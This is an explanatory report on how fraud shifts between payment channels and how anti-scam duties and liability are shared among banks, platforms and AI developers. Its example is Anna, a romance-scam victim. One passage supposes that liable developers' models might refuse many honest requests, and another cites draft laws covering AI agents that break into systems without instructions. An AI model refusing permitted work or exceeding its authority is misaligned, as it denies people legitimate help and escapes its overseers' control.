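In the UK, losses from redirected payments fell by £145 million between 2021 and 2025, while losses to malicious payees rose by £138 million. Much of this increase would probably have happened anyway, since reported investment-fraud losses in the United States nearly doubled between 2023 and 2025 without a British-style refund rule. The increase equals 95% of the fall, but that would be the share of fraud that moved to another method only if losses to malicious payees would otherwise have stayed the same.

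The shift between payment types is easier to estimate. If the UK's refund rule caused all of the £39 million rise in scams involving international transfers, that rise offset 53% of the £73 million fall that Frontier Economics estimated for Faster Payments. The true share could be much lower, because international scams may have been growing already. It could also be higher, because the 53% leaves out card payments and may miss money that victims first move into their own crypto accounts.

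Scammers could also have turned to countries where banks refund fewer victims, but the change would barely show in national totals. If all £73 million of the British fraud (roughly $100 million) had moved to the United States, it would have accounted for less than 3% of the roughly $4 billion increase in reported investment-fraud losses there between 2023 and 2025.

Australian banks have also tightened their checks, but there seems to be no published study of whether scammers responded by changing payment types or countries. The most direct test would be to follow individual victims after a bank blocks a payment, but no study seems to have done this.

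A bank could use its own records to test whether questioning payments moves fraud to other channels. If it questions every payment above a certain risk score, customers whose payments score just above and just below the cut-off should be very similar. The bank could compare how much the two groups later lost by card, through crypto exchanges or in transfers abroad. If the customers it questioned lost much more through these other routes, the check had mostly moved the fraud. The comparison would miss payments from accounts at other banks, so several banks would ideally do it together.

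### What makes the damage last

Offenders seem to suffer lasting damage when they have few substitutes, replacements are slow, and the pressure continues and reaches nearly every provider at once. This pattern has not been tested as a rule, because there are only a handful of cases and most differ in more than one of these respects.

Repeated action achieves little against something criminals can replace quickly. Seizing the booters' domains again in May 2023 had no clear effect, because they typically had new ones working within two hours. PayPal also acted repeatedly, but each account it closed could cost a booter the money in it. The software manufacturer that pursued pirates in 2011 also benefited because few banks would take the pirates as customers.

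The effect of closing a channel also depends on whether alternatives stay open. The 2022 seizures left the two largest booters running, so customers could switch to them. When the booter vDOS lost PayPal, its new card processors could have made up for the loss, but they closed its accounts as well.

AI models meet few of these conditions for an established scam group. Banning the group's accounts is more like seizing a domain than closing a merchant account, because the group can quickly open new accounts or switch models. Providers can keep banning it, but even if every AI company did so on the same day, the group could still use an open-weight model already on its computers.

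Beginners may give up when a channel is closed. Many customers of booter services, which sell denial-of-service attacks, gave up when paying became awkward, and warnings that the attacks were illegal seem to have discouraged new customers. A teenager who asks a chatbot how to run a scam might also give up after a refusal, especially if it explained the legal risk, though a worker in a scam compound doesn't have that choice. No study appears to have followed people after a refusal or a ban to see whether they switched models, carried on without AI or stopped.

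Payment services vary more. Merchant accounts come closest to meeting all four conditions, at least for frauds that need one for months. Mule accounts do badly on the first two conditions, since an account at almost any bank will do and sellers keep replacements in stock. However, a national law can make every bank act at once, as the UK's refund rule did. Scammers then gain less by moving to the bank with the weakest checks, though they can still use a bank abroad.

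The effect of freezing stablecoins is harder to judge, because it is unclear whether sellers on marketplaces such as Xinbi have a good substitute for USDT. Xinbi's planned move to USDD will test this. If sellers lose customers or have to offer large discounts after the move, freezes are doing lasting damage, but if they carry on as before, they didn't need USDT. No published study has yet measured the result.

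Karami, Park and McCoy suggested, but did not test, that payments between criminals are harder to disrupt than payments from ordinary consumers. If they are right, the victim's payment is a better target than the scammer's payment to a launderer or an AI seller. This advantage shrinks when the scammer coaches the victim through the payment, as in a romance scam.

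## How to divide the duty between AI companies, platforms and banks

Banks need not carry the whole duty to stop fraud, even if the victim's payment is the best place to stop it. Before a bank sees the payment, a social network may have introduced the scammer to the victim, and an AI company's model may have translated weeks of their messages. Lawmakers in several countries are now deciding what each of these companies must do, and who pays when one of them fails to do it.

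### Is safety a property of the model?

The best-known argument for putting most defences outside the model is in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 AI Snake Oil essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A phishing email may contain only a warning about a deadline and a request to open a link. The harm is in the linked page, which the model never processes. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, including honest marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences belong mainly where attacks reach their targets, such as in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

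They allow some exceptions. A model should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Refusing to produce any nude images can also be worthwhile, because honest users lose much less from that than from a refusal to write emails.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket rules against either do not help. The evidence on fraud partly supports him. A model translating a love letter lacks the context to tell whether it is part of a scam, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but several models in Squire's marketplace test recognised a suspicious demand for money and protected the buyer.

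In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell argue that restricting an AI capability is warranted when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and the restriction can target misuse without blocking too much legitimate use. Automated phishing is one of their examples. Restricting translation would block too much legitimate use. A restriction on cloning a particular person's voice comes closer to meeting the last condition, because a company can ask the speaker to record a sentence of consent, which takes an honest customer a few seconds.

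Restrictions also become harder to maintain as more developers acquire a capability. For this reason, Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that society should also prepare for capabilities it cannot contain. They divide the options into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. For fraud, a delayed payment is a defence and a refund is a remedy. Adaptation seems unavoidable for fraud, since anyone can already download models that translate and converse well.

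Narayanan and Kapoor repeated in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model. The technology blog Educated Guesswork reaches a similar view through a different argument. It considers guardrails modestly effective on hosted models but thinks it is impractical to stop sophisticated users, because they can switch to open models.

AI companies still have a duty to act. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far easier to monitor accounts than to build safety into a model, partly because an analyst can wait for evidence of an actual attack. They would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. So the disagreement is about how much a single request reveals, which varies between types of fraud.

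### What each company sees in one scam

Suppose a scammer writes to Anna, a retired teacher, on a social network. His profile is a week old, and he has sent the same greeting to 400 people. Anna replies, and they move to an encrypted messaging app. For six weeks he uses a chatbot to translate her messages and his replies. He then has it translate instructions for investing with "Meridian Trading", including an account number. Anna sends $2,000 from her bank, and two weeks later another $40,000.

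| Company | What it can see | What it cannot see | When it can best act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social network | A new profile writing to 400 strangers | The later conversation and the payments | Before Anna leaves for the messaging app |
| AI company | Affectionate messages to many people from one account, then payment instructions | Whether anyone paid | During the six weeks, or when the account number appears |
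| Anna's bank | A new payee, then an unusually large payment | The relationship and the false promises | Before the $40,000 leaves |
| Receiving bank | Several strangers paying a new company, and money leaving quickly | Why they paid | As the first payments arrive |

The social network could have stopped the scam at the lowest cost, but it had the weakest evidence of fraud, since people promoting a new business also write to strangers. Removing the scammer's profile after Anna had moved to the messaging app would not have ended the conversation. The messaging company could see only how often the two wrote to each other.

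The bank has the best chance of preventing the large loss but knows the least about the deception. If it asks Anna about the $40,000, she will probably repeat what the scammer told her. The AI company could contradict that story, but it does not know who she is or where she banks. The two can combine their evidence only through something both have recorded, which here is the account number.

### What sharing data could achieve

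A rough calculation shows why a shared list of suspect account numbers would be valuable. Suppose 1,000 of every million large payments to new payees are scams. A bank's own software flags half of the scams and 1% of the honest payments. The list includes the receiving accounts in 30% of scams and, by mistake, in 0.1% of honest payments. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, the results are:

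| Payments the bank would stop | Scams stopped | Honest payments stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by its software | 500 | 9,990 |
| Flagged by its software and on the list | 150 | About 10 |

The bank could block the 150 with some confidence and question the customers who made the other flagged payments. But this depends on an accurate list. If mistaken entries affected 1% of honest payments instead of 0.1%, the bank would stop about 100 honest payments along with the same 150 scams. The two kinds of evidence may also be wrong about the same payments, because an honest new business could look odd to the bank's software and end up on the list for the same reason.

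Banks in several countries already share fraud data with one another. In the United States, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects financial institutions that exchange information about suspected money laundering, but it does not cover AI companies or social networks. The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation will require payment firms to share fraud data, but IT Finanzmagazin's *Die PSR verlangt Betrugsdatenaustausch, doch in Deutschland fehlt die Koordination* (2026) warns that Germany lacks the coordination to do it.

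Sharing information between industries is newer. Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, runs an exchange through which banks report scams. In October 2024 it said that reports from two British banks, NatWest and Metro Bank, had led it to remove 20,000 accounts connected with a concert-ticket scam. It also said that in Australia, 102 reports from a banking-industry exchange had led it to remove about 8,000 adverts with fake celebrity endorsements. That is almost 80 adverts per report, so a bank's information about a few victims can expose a much larger operation. But Meta did not report how much less money the scammers took.

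AI companies have mostly taken part case by case, as when OpenAI and WhatsApp exchanged leads. There seems to be no public scheme for routinely sending banks the account numbers that appear in chatbot conversations, though this would have been the most useful step the AI company could take in Anna's case.

Privacy is a good reason for caution. A scammer's chatbot account contains his victims' messages, which may discuss illness, grief or sex. An AI company that searched every conversation for bank details would also read the conversations of honest customers, such as someone translating an invoice. EU data-protection law limits companies to the personal data they need for a stated purpose. An AI company could meet that limit more easily if an analyst first reviewed the chatbot account and the company then sent banks only the bank account number, the date and the reason for suspicion.

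A shared list also spreads mistakes. One company's wrong entry could lead every bank to refuse a person's payments, and a criminal might report an honest competitor. People would need a way to challenge entries, and old entries would have to expire because banks sometimes reassign account numbers.

### Who pays in Australia, Singapore and the EU

Sharing data costs money and creates legal risk, so a company that bears none of the loss has little reason to do it. The UK makes the sending and receiving banks split most refunds, while social networks and AI companies pay nothing. Other governments are extending the duty beyond banks.

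Australia's approach is the broadest. Banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms will have to prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams, according to *Scams Prevention Framework* by ASIC, the country's financial regulator. Most of these duties begin on 31 March 2027. The companies had to join a common complaints body, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, by 1 September 2026. They face penalties of up to A$50 million for each breach, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, and victims can sue for damages.

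Australian victims will not get an automatic refund for a large loss. Anna would have to complain that a company had failed in its duties, which is hard when that company holds the evidence. The government has proposed automatic compensation for losses below A$3,000, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm. That would spare people with small losses an investigation that costs more than they lost, but it would not cover Anna's $42,000.

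HSF Kramer (2026) reports that much of the detail, including the codes for each industry, was still in draft in mid-2026. Rules registered on 31 August set tests based on a platform's revenue and its number of active Australian users (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026), so small platforms may not be covered. Banks already face some pressure under older law. Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation* describes an A$35 million penalty against one retail bank for failings in scam prevention.

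Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, is narrower and more mechanical. It gives banks and telecoms companies short lists of duties. For example, banks must wait 12 hours after a customer sets up a new digital security token before allowing high-risk activity, and telecoms companies must filter text messages containing known phishing links. The bank bears the loss if it failed in a duty, the telecoms company bears it if the bank complied but the telecoms company did not, and the customer bears it if both complied.

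This order makes disputes quicker to settle, because an investigator only has to check the list. But the framework covers phishing in which a criminal obtains a customer's login details and makes the payment. It excludes scams in which the victim pays, so Anna would get nothing. To protect people in her position, Singapore has since July 2025 allowed police to restrict the bank account of someone who is about to pay a scammer and will not listen to warnings.

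In the EU, a bank must already refund payments that the customer did not authorise. In October 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) held that the bank must do so immediately, even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent. The case concerned a customer in Poland who lost about €700 after entering her login details on a fake bank website. Her bank may later try to recover the money from her, but it has to prove that she was grossly negligent.

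The planned Payment Services Regulation would go further. A bank would have to refund a customer who was tricked by someone posing as its staff, if the customer tells the bank and reports the fraud to the police. The bank would also be liable for customers' losses if it lacked suitable anti-fraud mechanisms, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). A bank that had refunded a victim could claim the money from an online platform that knew about the fraudulent content and did not remove it.

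The platform rule is weaker than the European Parliament's *Payment services deal* suggests, where the lead negotiator, René Repasi, calls it a win for the Parliament. Freshfields, a law firm, reports that negotiators dropped most of the specific liability rules they had discussed for technology companies and kept only the banks' right to recover losses from companies that host illegal content. If a bank does not have to refund the victim, it normally has no loss to recover. Anna believed she was investing and nobody posed as her bank, so neither her bank nor the platform would owe her anything unless the bank's own controls were inadequate.

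The regulation is not yet law. EU governments approved it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, but the Parliament still has to vote on that text (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). It would apply about 21 months after entering into force (Nonnemann, *New EU payment rules could expand fraud monitoring*). If it enters into force in January 2027, it would apply from around October 2028.

The table applies each set of rules to Anna's case, assuming that she paid an ordinary bank account in her own country.

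| Place | Who would compensate Anna | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Her bank and the receiving bank, half each | In force |
| Australia | Any bank, telecoms company or platform that failed in its duties | Most duties start in March 2027 |
| Singapore | Nobody, because she made the payments | In force |
| EU | Her bank, if its anti-fraud controls were inadequate | Awaiting the Parliament's vote |

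### Does any law make AI developers pay for fraud?

No law in force appears to make an AI developer compensate a fraud victim just because the scammer used its model. A victim could sue for negligence, but she would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, even though she was never its customer, and that reasonable care would have prevented the loss. The second point is particularly hard to prove if the scammer could have switched to another model.

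The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so it would not help Anna recover her savings. ChatGPT has come under the EU's strictest rules for online platforms, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* (2026). But a bank that refunded a customer would still struggle to recover the money from OpenAI under the planned payment rules, because they concern illegal content that a platform hosts, and a private translation of a love letter is not obviously illegal.

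US lawmakers have proposed several kinds of liability, mostly to address harms other than fraud. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal, would require safety frameworks and incident reports from leading developers, impose civil penalties, and give the government emergency powers over dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

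That wording would fit an AI agent that broke into a company's systems without instructions, but it fits a romance scam badly because the model does what the scammer asks. The draft could still reduce fraud indirectly if developers had to report large scam operations as incidents, but its sponsors describe it in terms of public safety, critical infrastructure and national security.

The draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A fraud victim is a third party, but a court would have to decide whether the agent or the criminal who instructed it caused her loss.

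According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems much like other products and make developers liable for defective design or failure to warn. A business that deploys someone else's model would take on a developer's liability if it substantially modified the model or intentionally misused it. This could make vendors of scam-translation software liable, but victims would still have to find them and collect damages. It is less clear that a chatbot is defective because it translates accurately for a criminal.

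Two Senate drafts would create a broader duty of care. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would also repeal Section 230, the law that protects online services from most claims over what their users post. That repeal might matter more for fraud than the AI provisions, because it would expose social networks to claims over scam adverts. The other draft would also let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Whether either duty covered fraud would depend on which harms courts thought a developer should have foreseen.

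Some state proposals cover only disasters. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) applies to "critical harms" and takes into account whether the developer acted intentionally or recklessly and whether it published a safety protocol. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, would make developers who release model weights strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years. Thousands of separate thefts of $42,000 might not count as a catastrophe, even if together they cost billions. The institute's product-liability bill is more relevant because it would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with each one's share based on its contribution to the harm (Future of Life Institute, 2026). In Anna's case, a court would have to decide what percentage of the harm to attribute to the translation.

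### How liability changes what companies spend

A company that bears a share a of fraud losses gains from a preventive measure when

cost of the measure < a × losses it prevents

Suppose a social network could prevent $3 million of fraud losses by spending $1 million on checking advertisers. The public would gain, but a network that bears none of the losses has no financial reason to do it. If it bore 20% of them, it would save $600,000, which is less than the checks cost. It would need to bear more than a third to come out ahead. Dividing every loss equally between a bank, a platform and an AI company would therefore leave all three with a weak incentive, because each would pay the full cost of its own measures and keep only a third of the savings.

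Liability for failing to meet a standard, as in Singapore, avoids this problem. A company that skips a required check may have to bear the whole loss, so it has a strong reason to comply. But once it complies, it owes nothing and has little reason to look for better checks, so regulators have to update the requirements as scammers adapt. Automatic liability, as in the UK, keeps rewarding banks that find new ways to stop fraud, but it makes careful banks pay for scams they could not have detected.

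The formula also shows that making AI companies pay for every fraud in which a scammer used their models could lead them to spend more on prevention than the public gains. Suppose scammers use one chatbot in frauds worth $10 million. Its developer could drive them all away for $2 million, but they would carry out 90% of the frauds with other models, so the measure would prevent only $1 million of fraud. A developer liable for the whole $10 million would still adopt it, and might also refuse many honest requests to avoid liability. These figures are illustrative, but established gangs would probably move a large share of their frauds to other models.

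If every developer faced the same liability, scammers would have fewer hosted models to switch to, but they would keep the open-weight models they already had. Liability could only discourage future releases of such models, which would also hurt everyone who uses them honestly.

Banks can also argue against bearing most of the loss. They see the payment at the end of a deception that other companies could have interrupted, and heavy liability gives them a reason to delay honest payments or turn away risky customers. But nearly all scam payments from bank accounts have to go through the banks' checks, however the scammer found the victim and whatever model wrote the messages. The receiving bank's responsibility is particularly hard to dispute, since it chose to open the account that received the money.

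Platforms can fairly object to paying for everything that follows a first contact, because they do not control payments and cannot read encrypted messages. The objection is much weaker for adverts, which platforms review and earn money from. The EU's rule applies once a platform knows about the content, so it gives platforms a reason to act on reports but not to look for scams themselves. Platforms might also remove honest adverts as soon as anyone complains, because leaving up a scam could cost them far more than losing one advertiser.

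Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers should morally bear some of the costs of harmful use, since they profit from beneficial use, but they acknowledge that the law offers no good way to enforce this. A duty to monitor accounts and report suspected scams would be easier to apply than liability for a share of each victim's loss. A regulator could check whether a company had investigated an account that sent affectionate messages to dozens of people and then translated payment instructions, without deciding how much of Anna's $42,000 loss the translation caused. The duty would also have to cover companies that host open-weight models, or scammers could switch to them to avoid monitoring.
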